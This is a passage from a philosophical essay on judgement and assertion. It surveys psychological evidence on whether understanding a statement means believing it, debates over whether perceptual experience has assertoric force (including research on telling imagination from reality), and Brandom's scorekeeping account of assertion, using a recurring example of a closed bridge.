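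The second experiment bears more directly on belief. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised related words, such as "optimist", in 626 milliseconds on average if they knew that the statement was true, 698 if they did not yet know whether it was true, and 721 if they knew it was false. On the Spinozan model, they should have responded as quickly after a statement of unknown truth as after a true one, but they were slower. A defender can reply that the students had time to suspend their initial belief, particularly as they knew that they would sometimes learn only later whether a statement was true, although the shorter this initial belief is supposed to be, the harder it is to test for.

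Background knowledge also affects whether people accept a statement. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann reported in 2009 that distraction did little to stop readers from rejecting false statements that clearly conflicted with what they knew. Readers who were asked only to check spelling were also slower to confirm that a word was spelled correctly when it completed a false sentence. This suggests that readers check statements against their knowledge as part of reading, even when nobody has asked them to. Marie Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment in 2022 with statements that varied in plausibility, and the bias towards "true" did not hold for the implausible ones. James's version of the default fits both studies, because prior knowledge contradicts the false and implausible statements from the start.

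Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested whether the mind tags only falsehoods. In a 2013 study, people read trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half of the time. Those who knew in advance how reliable each source was later remembered the sources of true and false statements equally well, and better than people who hadn't known. If the mind tagged only falsehoods, this knowledge should have helped with the false statements but not the true ones. In a 2019 study, they found that distraction also impaired memory for the feedback "true", contrary to the 1990 results.

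Pantazi and colleagues object that much of the research against a bias towards belief, including the studies by Hasson, by Richter and by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, uses lists of unrelated statements. Their last experiment suggests that such lists make the bias look weaker than it is in a connected story. This is a good reason not to dismiss the bias, but it doesn't help the Spinozan model much. The Hopi experiment used a list too, and people understand statements in a list just as they do in a story, so if understanding a statement were enough for believing it, the arrangement shouldn't matter.

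### Mandelbaum's defence

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a strong version of the Spinozan view in "Thinking Is Believing" (2014). He holds that people automatically believe every proposition that comes to mind, including those they only imagine, and that rejecting a proposition takes effort and can only happen later. This would explain why distraction interferes with rejection but not with acceptance.

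The obvious objection is that people seem able to consider an idea without believing it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this may be an illusion of introspection. Mandelbaum can give a similar reply, because he treats beliefs as states that psychologists identify by their effects, whether or not the person would endorse them. He also thinks minds store beliefs in separate fragments, so one person can hold contradictory beliefs. The emergency planner might then believe both that the bridge is closed, because she has just supposed it, and that it is open, because she drove over it this morning.

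He finds further support in beliefs that persist after being refuted. Pantazi and colleagues report that many studies have found that people go on drawing conclusions about themselves and others from information they know to be false. In a typical experiment, a participant hears that she did well on a test, then learns that the experimenter made up the score, and still rates her ability more highly than she otherwise would. Such cases show that beliefs are hard to get rid of, but not that understanding a statement is enough to create one, because she first heard her score from someone she had good reason to trust.

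Mandelbaum's reply about fragments also has a problem. Supposing that there is a closure doesn't make the planner cancel her drive home, and she stops using the supposition when the drill ends. On a functional account of judgement, these are reasons to say that she never believed there was a closure. To still call her state a belief, Mandelbaum needs some other effect that it shares with ordinary beliefs and that mere suppositions would lack.

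### Remembering, acting and judging

Suppose the driver reads "The bridge is closed" in a message that his phone marks as false. He may judge, as he reads it, that the bridge is closed. He may remember the message the next day as true. Or he may remember that it was false but still feel uneasy enough to take the northern road. Any of these can happen without the others.

The experiments with invented words and faces measured memory. Some students may have judged the statements false when they saw the feedback and forgotten this later, so their test answers are only indirect evidence of what they first believed. The prison-sentence task measured how false details influenced a decision. A false detail about a weapon can make a robber seem more frightening even to someone who knows he had no weapon, just as a frightening film can make a person check the locks. On a functional account, the false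 detail would count as a judgement only if it served as a premise, for example in the reasoning "he was armed, so he deserves longer."

The glark experiment came closest to measuring judgement, because students had to say whether each statement was true. But they answered about ten seconds after first reading it, and three times out of four they correctly rejected the falsehoods they had speed-read. Their errors show that reading a statement can influence a later judgement, but not that every reader had believed it in the meantime.

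Justin Steinberg, who writes on Spinoza's psychology, notes that researchers have disputed the merits of the "so-called" Spinozan theory for several decades. There is good evidence that people tend to take statements as true, and that marking a statement as false often fails to cancel its effects. The evidence that understanding a statement always involves believing it is much weaker, and the findings about prior knowledge and plausibility count against that claim. James's version of the default fits the evidence better. A new thought may well start out with force when a person knows nothing against it, roughly as with Spinoza's boy and his winged horse. But the driver who has just crossed the bridge can understand the message without ever believing it.

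## Does perceptual experience make claims?

The driver who has just crossed the bridge can read "The bridge is closed" without believing it. If he then looks in his mirror and sees workers swinging a barrier across the road behind him, it is much harder for him to stay unconvinced. Many philosophers explain this by saying that seeing has assertoric force of its own, but they mean different things by it. There are at least four theses about the driver's experience:

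- It *feels* as if it reveals how things are. Susanna Siegel and Nicholas Silins call this felt character *phenomenal force*.
- It *inclines* him to believe that there is a barrier. Chasid and Weksler, in *Belief-like Imaginings and Perceptual (Non-)Assertoricity*, adopt this as their minimal definition of assertoric force in perception.
- It *states* that there is a barrier, whereas a wish for a barrier only represents one. Kathrin Glüer and Mohan Matthen hold versions of this view, and M. G. F. Martin attributes it to his opponents.
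- It contains a *claim* that the driver can accept or reject for reasons. Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell defended this view.

These theses are distinct, because seeming to see something and being inclined to believe it can each occur without the other. A hypnotist could incline the driver to believe there is a barrier when he doesn't seem to see one. Someone wearing a virtual-reality headset may seem to see a barrier in front of her without any inclination to believe it is there.

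### Seeing a barrier and visualising one

The main argument for phenomenal force rests on comparing seeing with other mental states. Siegel and Silins contrast seeing a black dot with visualising one, wondering whether there is one, and wanting one. They say that only seeing the dot "purports to reveal how the world is". Matthen gives the example of looking down at his hands as he types, which Gregory (2024) discusses in *Perception, force, and content*. The keyboard seems to really be there, in a way it doesn't when he only visualises it. Matthen concludes that looking produces visual states with "an implied assertion operator". This operator would be a mental counterpart of Frege's judgement stroke, and mental images would lack it.

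Martin and Glüer distinguish mental states in a similar way. In Martin's terms, a desire or a speculation has *semantic* representation because it has a content. A belief also has *stative* representation because it states that its content is true. Glüer calls states with assertoric force strong representations and the rest weak, and she connects force with direction of fit. In her view, experiences have the same direction of fit as beliefs, and imaginings have a "null" one. But guesses also have the same direction of fit as beliefs, so direction of fit cannot be all there is to force.

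Visualising also involves a commitment, which complicates the comparison. *Transparency and imagining seeing* (Dorsch 2010) sets out Martin's argument for this. If someone visualises a green tree, by default there is a green tree in the situation she is imagining. People can learn from visualising. In an example of Timothy Williamson's, a walker sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have landed without the bush. He visualises it bouncing down the slope into a lake, and so comes to know that it would have landed there. He could not learn this if his imagining left open whether the slope and the lake were parts of one situation.

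Tyler Burge replies that the image itself is neutral and that the commitment comes from an accompanying supposition. Martin answers that a visual experience is neutral about an object only when it presents something else in its place. A man who mistakes a wax figure for his friend may walk closer and see that it is wax. His experience then no longer commits him to his friend's presence, but only because it now presents a wax figure, and it does commit him to the presence of that figure. If visualising a tree were neutral about the tree, we would expect to find some substitute, such as an inner picture, when we attended to what we were visualising, but we find only the tree.

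If Martin is right, seeing and visualising both present things as being so, but differ in where they present them as being so. The driver's experience places the barrier on the road behind him, while his daydream places it in an imagined scene. This resembles Pagin's idea that force applies a content to the actual world. The comparison is good evidence that seeing has a distinctive feel, but weaker evidence that seeing states anything, since "stating" may only be another name for the difference we noticed between seeing and visualising.

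### Giving a reason for belief

The other main argument starts from the fact that seeing a barrier gives the driver a reason to believe it is there, while visualising one does not. Philosophers known as *dogmatists* hold that an experience can justify a belief without help from other beliefs. Some explain this by phenomenal force. As Siegel and Silins put it, experiences are similar enough to beliefs to justify them, but not so similar that experiences need justification too.

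Sellars went further in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He described John, a necktie seller whose new electric lighting makes a blue tie look green. John learns to say that the tie *looks* green, rather than that he sees that it *is* green. According to Sellars, the claim that the tie is green is present in both cases. Someone who says that John sees that the tie is green endorses the claim, while someone who says that it merely looks green to him withholds endorsement. Sellars cautiously wrote that an experience makes a claim "so to speak", and he promised to justify this way of talking later, which he did by modelling thought on speech.

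McDowell's argument in *Mind and World* (1994) is about justification. *Perceptual Justification and Objectual Attitudes* reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. If the driver's experience justifies his belief that there is a barrier, it must give him a reason for the belief, and not merely cause it.
2. It can give him a reason only if its content stands in logical relations to the content of the belief, for example by implying it or making it probable.
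3. Only propositions stand in such relations.
4. So his experience must have a propositional content, of the kind that he can also judge to be true.

*Perceptual Justification and Objectual Attitudes* rejects this argument. One objection is that propositional content is not enough for justification, since the driver's hope that there is a barrier has such content but doesn't justify believing that there is one. Another is that something other than a proposition might justify a belief. Seeing a dog may be more like exclaiming "Dog!" than like saying that there is a dog in the yard. The exclamation is correct if a dog is there, although the word "dog" by itself is neither true nor false. On this model, experience could have force even if it had no propositional content.

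McDowell later gave up the conclusion. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), he still held that experience draws on a person's concepts, but no longer held that its content is propositional. He thought instead that experience brings things into view in a form that the person can then use in judgements.

Something can also give a person a reason without making a claim. Suppose the clerk reads three metres on a flood gauge on one of the bridge's piers. She has a reason to close the bridge, though the gauge has made no claim. A dogmatist will say that she also needs to believe that the gauge works, whereas the driver needs no further belief about his eyes. That may be so, but it shows only that experience has something the gauge lacks, which could be the felt presence of the barrier rather than a claim.

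### Lines that go on looking unequal

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two parallel lines of the same length have fins at their ends, pointing inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both.

A viewer who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still feels that her experience reveals how things are. Unlike lines in a daydream, they appear to be there in front of her, and one still looks longer.

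Philosophers disagree about whether she is still *inclined* to believe that the lines differ. Chasid and Weksler think she is. She may wonder whether she measured carefully or whether the lines were drawn accurately, and they take such doubts to reveal the inclination. Gregory takes illusions to be cases in which things look a certain way to someone who neither believes they are that way nor is inclined to believe it. Each description seems right about some viewers. A student who sees the illusion for the first time may reach for the ruler again. A psychologist who has printed the figure in her lecture notes for thirty years probably has no doubts left, but the lines still look just as unequal to her. If so, the way things look usually produces an inclination to believe, but things can look that way without it.

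The illusion is a greater problem for the view that experience states things as beliefs do. Someone who believes both that the lines are equal and that they are unequal has contradicted herself and ought to change her mind, but someone who knows that they are equal and sees them as unequal has nothing to correct. Glüer, who holds that experiences *are* beliefs, avoids the contradiction by treating the viewer's experience as a true belief that the lines *look* unequal. This is consistent, but it gives up the natural idea that the illusion involves an error about the lines.

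Sellars and McDowell can describe the viewer's situation well by saying that her experience puts a claim to her, which she declines. But we don't criticise her experience for being unreasonable, as we would criticise a belief that persisted despite measurement with a ruler. We assess whether *she* would be right to accept that the lines are unequal. So the illusion lets them say that experience gives a person something to assess, but not that the experience itself takes a position.

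### Can the force be separated from what we see?

Matthen argues that force is not part of an experience's content. A belief and a hope can have the same content, but only the belief commits a person to it, so the commitment must come from the attitude. He thinks seeing and visualising differ in the same way. If the driver can visualise exactly what he saw without it seeming to be there, the force of his experience was separate from its content.

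Gregory points out that this assumes a mental image can match an experience exactly. He thinks some contents of experience may be *inherently presentational*, meaning that nobody can have a mental state with that content unless things seem to them to be that way. For example, the driver might say that the barrier looks "exactly like *that*". Gregory doubts that we can always divide such contents into a neutral list of properties and a further message that something has them.

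Any arrangement of objects can be represented without being presented as real, so Gregory locates the difference in *how* an experience represents things. He compares this to Frege's modes of presentation. The names "Barbara Cartland" and "Marcus Belfrey" belonged to one author, but someone can believe that Cartland was an author without believing that Belfrey was, because the two beliefs pick her out in different ways. Similarly, the way an experience gives the barrier's colour as present might be part of its content.

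He argues for this by inference to the best explanation. If the driver tries to recall the barrier tonight, the red in his mental image will probably be less vivid than the red he saw, and the image will also leave out some of how the barrier looked. We should expect this if part of the original content was inherently presentational, because an image that lacks the feeling of presence could not include that part.

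One objection is that we could then never remember or think about what we have seen. Gregory replies that a sketchy memory can still be accurate as far as it goes. The way the experience presents the shade of red is inherently presentational, but the shade itself is not. So the driver can name the shade and later deny that his neighbour's car is that colour, without seeming to see it. Gregory also accepts that images capture some of what we see, since it would otherwise be odd to call them visual. This gives him a partial test. If a mere image can fully show a feature, experience does not present that feature in an inherently presentational way.

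The argument is less convincing than the idea behind it. Mental images might be poor for a different reason, such as that the brain produces weaker and less precise signals without input from the eyes. The shortfall would then be an accident of how we are built. The features that images do capture also raise a problem. If the driver can visualise the barrier's straight shape exactly, that shape is not inherently presentational. Yet when he saw the barrier, its shape seemed just as present as its colour, so something other than the content of "straight" must explain why. Perhaps the shape seems present because it is the shape of a patch of colour that seems present, but Gregory would need to argue for that.

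*Pure intentionalism* is the view that the content of an experience fixes everything about how it feels. The feeling of presence seems to be part of how seeing feels. If it is, pure intentionalists cannot agree with Matthen that a neutral image might share the whole content of an experience, and they need inherently presentational contents. But Gregory's account of these contents doesn't suit them, because it relies partly on the feeling of presence, which they want to explain by the content.

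One way out is to deny that presence is part of how an experience feels. Jérôme Dokic and Jean-Rémy Martin cite people with derealisation disorder, one of whom described looking out at a world that might be a picture. They conclude that the sense of reality is extra and can go missing while the perceptual experience stays the same. Gregory thinks these people still seem to encounter something real but disturbingly strange. The comparisons made by people with the disorder give him some support, since they also describe the world as painted or like a stage, and a painted surface or a stage would still be there in front of them.

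### Travis: the senses are silent

All of this assumes that experience represents things as being some way. Charles Travis denies this in "The Silence of the Senses" (2004). He follows J. L. Austin, who said that our senses are "dumb" and tell us nothing, true or false. On this view, seeing makes the driver aware of his surroundings, and any claim about them is one he makes himself.

Travis argues that if experience represented things as being so, a perceiver should be able to tell from how things look what it represents. The scene in the driver's mirror looks like a closed bridge, but it looks equally like a film set of one, or a plywood barrier that someone has put up as a prank. How the scene looks therefore doesn't determine which of these his experience represents.

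Another use of "looks" does pick out a single content. Someone who notices lorries turning round may say, "It looks as if the bridge is closed." But this reports what the evidence suggests to her, and she could say it with her eyes shut after hearing the traffic news. So Travis thinks that the looks that fix a content belong to thought, not vision. He can say that the Müller-Lyer lines really have the look of unequal lines, as a wax figure has the look of a man. On this view, a viewer who concludes that the lines are unequal has been misled, but her visual experience has not represented anything falsely.

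A representationalist can reply that the content of an experience may be unspecific. A real barrier and a plywood one can share a colour and a shape, and the driver's experience may represent only that something red and straight lies across the road. Siegel similarly argues in *The Contents of Visual Experience* (2010) that experiences present properties as belonging to things and are inaccurate if nothing there has those properties.

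The Müller-Lyer lines are also a problem for Travis. They resemble unequal lines, but they resemble equal lines with fins even more, since that is what they are, so resemblance alone doesn't explain why they look unequal. Travis could say that viewers are used to concluding that such lines are unequal, but the viewer with the ruler no longer concludes this, and the lines still look unequal to her. It is hard to describe this without saying that her experience presents the lines as unequal when they are equal.

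On this reply, an experience has conditions under which it is accurate, but having such conditions is not enough to make a claim. If the float of the flood gauge sticks, the reading is wrong, but the gauge has not made a false claim. Travis therefore seems to be wrong that experience represents nothing, but he has a good case against inferring directly from an experience being inaccurate that it claimed something false.

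### A spot on the mirror

Chasid and Weksler accept that experience represents, and argue that it can lose its force without changing its content. In their central case, John looks in a mirror and sees what looks like a spot on his nose. He moves his head and sees that the spot is on the glass, then moves back until it again looks as if the spot is on his nose. They hold that his last experience has the same content and sensory character as his first, though only the first inclined him to believe that he had a spot on his nose.

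Chasid and Weksler argue that resisting an inclination to believe an experience produces a noticeable tension between the experience and what the person believes. This is their answer to the objection that every perceptual experience inclines us to believe it, and that John simply resists. They compare two versions of another case. Maggie has excellent evidence that her honest friend Jim is abroad, and then sees someone who looks just like him stealing a library book. In one version she can't stop wondering whether it is Jim, so her experience has force in spite of her evidence. In the other she is merely amused, and pretends that she is watching Jim steal. John, who isn't checking his nose, is like the amused Maggie.

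Another objection is that John may have an inclination too slight or too deeply buried to trouble him. Chasid and Weksler ask how anyone could tell. If inclinations need not show up in a person's doubts or reasoning, we might as well say that visualising a banana slightly inclines people to believe it is there. But they are willing to grant the point, since they can still ask why John's inclination is so much weaker than that of someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines.

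They explain this by appealing to imagination. Borrowing from Kendall Walton's work on fiction, they hold that what people imagine can shape what they see, much as beliefs can. If Jill believes that Jack is angry, his face may look angry to her. It may also look angry if she only imagines that he is, but then she won't be inclined to believe it. Imaginings are about what is true in an imagined world, and so are the experiences they shape. An imagining's lack of assertoric force would not be enough to remove the inclination to believe, because a desire for rain also lacks assertoric force, yet it can make someone seem to see rain and believe that it is raining.

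Chasid and Weksler don't claim that imagination explains every case. A stick half in water looks bent, but most people aren't tempted to believe it is. They accept that familiarity may explain this, although they also consider whether people imagine that the stick is bent. The simpler explanation, without imagination, would also work for John, because he has just seen the spot slide off his nose when he moved, which is unusually good evidence about where it is.

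Whatever the explanation, the case shows less about force than it first seems to. John's last experience still differs from *visualising* a spot on his nose, because he sees a face in front of him with what looks like a spot on it. If phenomenal force is the feeling that an experience reveals how things are, he may have lost the inclination and kept the feeling. A sceptic could add that he now sees a spot on the glass and merely imagines it on his nose, so the content has changed after all. The evidence cannot rule this out, since it is a description of what John's experience would be like.

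### Perky's hidden pictures

Chasid and Weksler, like several other philosophers, appeal to an experiment that the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky published in 1910. She asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, at a particular place on a wall or screen. Without telling them, she used a hidden lantern to project faint pictures of the same objects there. According to Dijkstra and Fleming's *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), none of the participants noticed that the pictures were real, and they thought they were only imagining the objects.

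Philosophers often conclude that Perky's participants *saw* a banana but were not inclined to believe in it. Chasid and Weksler add that the participants must have been imagining a banana as they saw it, and that this removed the force of the seeing. But one participant said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real", which suggests that the banana did seem real to this person, who overruled the appearance because of what the experimenter had said. If so, the participants' experiences still had phenomenal force, even though the participants did not believe in the banana.

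Later researchers mostly measured how well people detect a stimulus instead. In Sydney Segal's experiments, a stimulus appeared on half the trials, and participants said whether they had seen it and how certain they were. Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, reports the *d′* values from one study by Segal and Fusella. *d′* measures how well people distinguish trials with a stimulus from trials without one, and zero means they can't do so at all. It was 2.74 when participants had no image in mind and 1.70 when they were imagining something. Imagining made them worse at detecting the stimulus, but hardly changed how willing they were to say "yes".

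Psychologists call this loss of sensitivity the Perky effect. It is well supported, and distraction alone does not explain it. Reeves reports that in his experiments with Catherine Craver-Lemley, the effect lasted four or five seconds after people had cleared the image from their minds, and disappeared if they imagined the object behind the target instead of on top of it. He now argues that an image both strengthens a matching signal and adds noise, so imagining helps people see very faint stimuli but hinders them with clearer ones. These findings do not confirm the philosophers' reading of Perky, because somebody who misses a stimulus may have had no visual experience of it at all, rather than one that lacks force.

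Attempts to repeat Perky's original result, in which people mistake a real picture for an imagined one, have had mixed success. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) notes that some of these attempts gave each participant many trials. Once people suspect that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them, and the experiment no longer tests what Perky tested.

### How the brain tells seeing from imagining

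Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming avoided this problem by surprising each participant only once. They recruited 400 people online and analysed the results of 272. Each person watched flickering noise on a screen and tried ten times to imagine a grating, a pattern of stripes, tilted left or right. After each attempt they rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth attempt a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. For some participants it tilted the same way as the imagined one, and for the others it was at right angles to it. The researchers then asked whether there had been a grating on the screen.

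The paper compares three models. In each, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, V is the strength of the imagined signal, and α is a weight. The brain judges that something is real if the resulting strength is above a threshold.

- If the brain keeps the sources separate, only X counts, and imagining makes no difference.
- If it explains away what it expects to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, the strength is αX − V. Imagining a grating should then make a matching real one seem *less* real.
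- If it mixes the sources, the strength is V + αX. Imagining a grating should then make a matching real one seem *more* real.

The results fitted the mixing model. When the real grating matched the imagined one, 41% of participants said it was real, compared with 25% when it did not match. Participants who called a matching grating real also rated their *imagery* on that trial as more vivid (3.12 on average) than those who thought they had only imagined it (2.16). Perky's result would lead one to expect the opposite.

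Participants might have been rating the real grating instead of their imagery, so in a second experiment, with 339 participants, the researchers never showed a grating. Forty people still reported that one had been there, and they rated their imagery on that trial at 2.8, compared with 2.29 for everyone else. They had apparently mistaken a strong mental image for something on the screen.

Among people who saw a matching grating, those who wrongly called it imagined had reported *more* vivid images on the earlier trials. This doesn't fit a single fixed threshold for everybody, which should have made vivid imaginers more likely to call the grating real. Perhaps people set the threshold partly by how vivid their own images usually are. Dijkstra and Fleming also suggest that it may depend on circumstances. In 1910, for example, someone who seemed to see a banana on a bare wall had little reason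 to suspect a projector. They consider other explanations of Perky's result, including that it was a chance result in a small sample.

They also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people and found that the same frontal regions and part of the insula tracked both how vivid an imagined picture was and how visible a real one was. A computer program trained to tell strong from weak experiences in one task could do so in the other with 52% to 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the overlap is real but slight. Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025) later found, in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, that judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region in the middle stages of visual processing. Fluctuations there predicted, trial by trial, when people would confuse imagining with seeing, and the region interacted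 with a frontal network that encoded the judgement "real" or "not real".

In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why the brain has to distinguish imagining from perceiving. Someone who imagines a couch to find out whether it will fit through a door needs what her visual system has learned about how objects look as they turn. A second visual system just for imagining would be wasteful, so the brain reuses the one it has. It must then work out whether that system's activity reflects a real couch or an imagined one. Richness of detail and a sense of control are clues, but neither is decisive. Images sometimes come to mind unbidden, and people have some control over what they see, through attention.

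This research bears on Matthen's "assertion operator". If the brain judges reality by the strength of a signal, it has no separate mark for "this is so". The difference between seeing and imagining would then be closer to Hume's early idea that belief is a matter of force and vivacity. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters describe a dispute over this between Hakwan Lau, who proposes a dedicated signal that labels activity as real, and Fleming, whose theory relies mainly on vividness. A dedicated signal would be the nearest thing in the brain to Frege's judgement stroke. The evidence so far favours strength, although the frontal network's yes-or-no response means that Lau could still be right.

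But these experiments measured what people judged, and the people who answered "no" included both those who saw a grating and took it for imagination and those who saw nothing. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, separate two levels at which people can tell reality from imagination. In a lucid dream, for example, the experience feels real but the dreamer knows that it isn't. Phenomenal force belongs to the level of feeling, so asking whether a grating was on the screen does not isolate it.

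### Is the force literally assertoric?

The evidence best supports the thesis that experience feels as if it reveals how things are. This feeling distinguishes seeing from visualising, and viewers who have measured the lines and lucid dreamers still have it. There is also good evidence that experience usually inclines people to believe what it presents, but the bent stick and the practised psychologist suggest that it need not. The thesis that experience *states* things is defensible only in the weak sense that experience represents the actual surroundings, accurately or inaccurately, and people's beliefs follow it unless something stops them. The illusions and the brain research don't require a stronger thesis. As for the thesis that experience contains a claim, Sellars and McDowell are right that people can accept or reject what they seem to see, but it doesn't follow that anyone or anything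 had claimed it before they accepted it.

An experience is not literally an assertion in any of these senses, since seeing a barrier is not a public act. "Assertoric" could still be literal in a broader sense if having the experience amounted to *taking* it to be true that there is a barrier. On a functional account of judgement, though, the viewer with the ruler does not take it to be true that the lines are unequal, because her experience doesn't change when she measures them and she won't rely on it to cut a piece of wood. Glüer's theory comes closest to a literal reading because it counts the experience as a belief, but the viewer then believes only that the lines *look* unequal.

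The driver who glances in his mirror has no ruler to check what he sees and no reason to doubt it. He sees the barrier and believes it is there, probably at once. That is why it is natural to say that his eyes told him the bridge was closed, although only the driver has taken this to be true.

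## Does judging require a public practice of giving reasons?

The driver who sees the barrier in his mirror judges that the bridge is closed before he says a word to anyone. If he then radios the news to his depot, Frege would say that he is communicating a judgement he has already made. Brandom (2019), in *Asserting*, first published in 1983, reverses this order by explaining asserting by its place in a public practice of giving and asking for reasons, and then explaining believing in terms of asserting. If he is right, a creature that had never taken part in such a practice might see the barrier and stop, but it would not have made any judgement.

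### Licences and duties

Brandom starts from Frege's idea that to assert a sentence is to put it forward as true, which he takes to mean offering it as a premise. When a clerk tells a driver that the bridge is closed, she licenses him to infer that lorries can't cross there and to tell others so. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage licenses only the other characters to draw conclusions, so the audience doesn't leave.

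A licence is useful only if people need one. A theatre ticket, for example, entitles its holder to a seat because people without tickets may not sit down. So if anyone may assert anything, the clerk has given the driver no permission he didn't already have. But if asserting requires an entitlement, the clerk needed one too, and it is unclear where she got it.

Brandom answers that the clerk also takes on a duty. If someone appropriately challenges her claim, she must defend it by asserting other things that support it. Until someone does, everybody treats the claim as in order. If she can't defend it, it loses its authority and others may no longer rely on it. She can also end her duty by withdrawing the claim.

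Hearers who rely on the clerk can pass challenges back to her. If the driver repeats her claim and somebody asks how he knows, he may answer that the clerk told him and refer further questions to her. Brandom thinks assertion would be pointless without this. A speaker who offered to defend her claims but let nobody rely on them would have no reason to defend them.

Some speakers give no reasons, such as a pope whose authority nobody is allowed to question, or a religious enthusiast who admits that he can't justify what he says. Brandom counts both as asserting, because others can still take their word for it, but he argues that taking someone's word makes sense only among people who usually have to justify their claims. Eyewitnesses are another special case. A farmer who reports a barrier can answer a challenge by saying "Look for yourself." Brandom suggests that the farmer is deferring to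 the world, as though the world had made the assertion and he had overheard it. Brandom calls this description idiosyncratic, and the rest of his account doesn't depend on it.

### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom developed this account into a theory of *scorekeeping*. Each participant tracks everyone's *commitments* (the claims they are responsible for) and *entitlements* (the claims they have a right to make). Every assertion, challenge or withdrawal changes the score. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

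Suppose a clerk, a driver and a farmer agree about what counts as a reason for what. The table shows the score after each move in a short exchange with two alternative endings.

| Move | Clerk | Driver | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk tells the driver that the bridge is closed. | Committed to the closure, and entitled by default. | Not committed, but may repeat the claim on her authority. | Not yet involved. |
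| The driver tells the farmer that the bridge is closed, so lorries need the northern road. | As before. | Committed to both claims. Entitled to the closure through the clerk, and to the point about lorries by inference. | Not committed, but may repeat both claims on the driver's authority. |
| The farmer says that he has seen a bus cross, and asks the driver how he knows. | As before. | Still committed to both claims, but his entitlement is in question. | Committed to a bus having crossed, and entitled by default. |
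| The driver refers him to the clerk, and the farmer asks her. | Still committed, but must now defend her claim. | Still committed. He has answered the challenge, but his entitlement depends on her reply. | As before. |
| Ending A: the clerk shows an order that closed the bridge after the bus crossed. | Committed and entitled to the closure and to what she says about the order. | Committed and entitled to both his claims. | Keeps his claim about the bus, and may now repeat the others'. |
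| Ending B: the clerk admits that she has no idea where she heard it. | Committed until she withdraws the claim, but no longer entitled to it. | Committed until he withdraws his claims, and not entitled unless he finds reasons of his own. | Keeps his claim about the bus, but may not repeat the others'. |

In ending A the farmer's objection fails because a bus could have crossed before the closure, so his claim is compatible with the clerk's.

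Speakers are also committed to things that have not occurred to them. If the only bus to the driver's village uses the bridge, he is committed to there being no bus tonight, even if he hasn't thought of it. Brandom therefore distinguishes two lists for each speaker: the claims she is prepared to assert and defend, and a longer list of everything that others may hold her to. In his theory, these lists replace the traditional notion of belief.

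Scorekeepers can grant that a claim is justified without accepting it. In Brandom's example, a woman says there is a candle in front of her, and a bystander knows she is looking into a mirror. He can agree that she is entitled to her claim, given what she can see, but he won't draw conclusions from it. On this account, taking a claim to be true is being prepared to assert it oneself.

Ordinary speakers seem to draw the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments on false statements that the speaker had good reason to believe. In a 2013 study by John Turri, Maria wrongly believes that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants answered "No" when asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. But Markus Kneer found that an overwhelming majority of people considered well-supported false statements permissible, and he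 later got similar results in several countries. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann explained the conflict by showing that Turri's participants had taken "should" to mean what would serve Maria's aims. When the question was clearly about what she was allowed to say, most people accepted her statement. This supports Brandom's distinction between entitlement and truth, although a theory that doesn't base meaning on social practice could draw it too.

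### Committing oneself without asserting

Brandom's account is one of several *commitment accounts* of assertion. C. S. Peirce held that a person who asserts something accepts penalties, at least moral ones, if it turns out to be false and she has no good excuse. William Alston similarly said that she makes herself liable to blame. On their accounts, the clerk is responsible for the truth of her statement that the bridge is closed, whereas Brandom makes her responsible for answering challenges to it. Katherine Hawley compares asserting to promising to speak truthfully. One difficulty is that people can weaken an assertion by adding "maybe", but "I promise that maybe I will do it" is hardly a promise.

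Kissine (2008) argues that someone can assert a claim without committing to justify it. He distinguishes this commitment from a commitment to the claim's truth, which he thinks people make even when they guess or conjecture. Green says much the same about sheer guesses.

A persistent liar might also seem to assert things without commitment. Pagin mentions a thirteen-year-old psychopath who boasted to an interviewer about lying to people's faces, and wonders what sense of commitment such a boy could have. Brandom has a good reply, because on his account commitment is a social status, not a feeling. The boy's mother can hold him to what he said, as a bank can hold a borrower to a loan he never meant to repay.

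Pagin's better-known objection is that people can take on the commitment and still not assert the claim. Applied to the bridge, his test case is a clerk who says:

"I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition that the bridge is closed."

She has now committed herself, yet Pagin denies that she has asserted that the bridge is closed. What she said could be true even if the bridge were open, because it is only about her own commitment. The same method applies to any theory that identifies assertion with a social effect, since a speaker can announce that she is producing that effect. Adding Brandom's licence to the definition doesn't help, because the clerk could also say, "and I hereby authorise you to rely on it."

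John MacFarlane and Manuel García-Carpintero reply that what she *says* differs from what she *asserts*. Her sentence describes an undertaking, but by uttering it she asserts that the bridge is closed. This is plausible for the clerk. A driver who heard her would take the northern road, and if he later found the bridge open, he would not accept the excuse that she had only been talking about her commitments. People often assert one thing with a sentence that means another, as with the question about Joan's purple hat.

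But the reply doesn't restore the definition. Marsili and Green, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, consider Pagin's test unreliable but accept that assertion is more than its social effects. *Extending Pagin's Gambit* (Hansen 2026) treats the objection as a chess gambit that gives philosophers a more precise understanding of assertion, though with some drawbacks for their approach to speech acts. Besides accepting responsibility if the bridge isn't closed, the speaker presents it *as closed*, which is an obvious candidate for the missing element. If assertion includes this, turning the public commitment inward would not be enough to explain judgement.

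### If every claim is open to challenge

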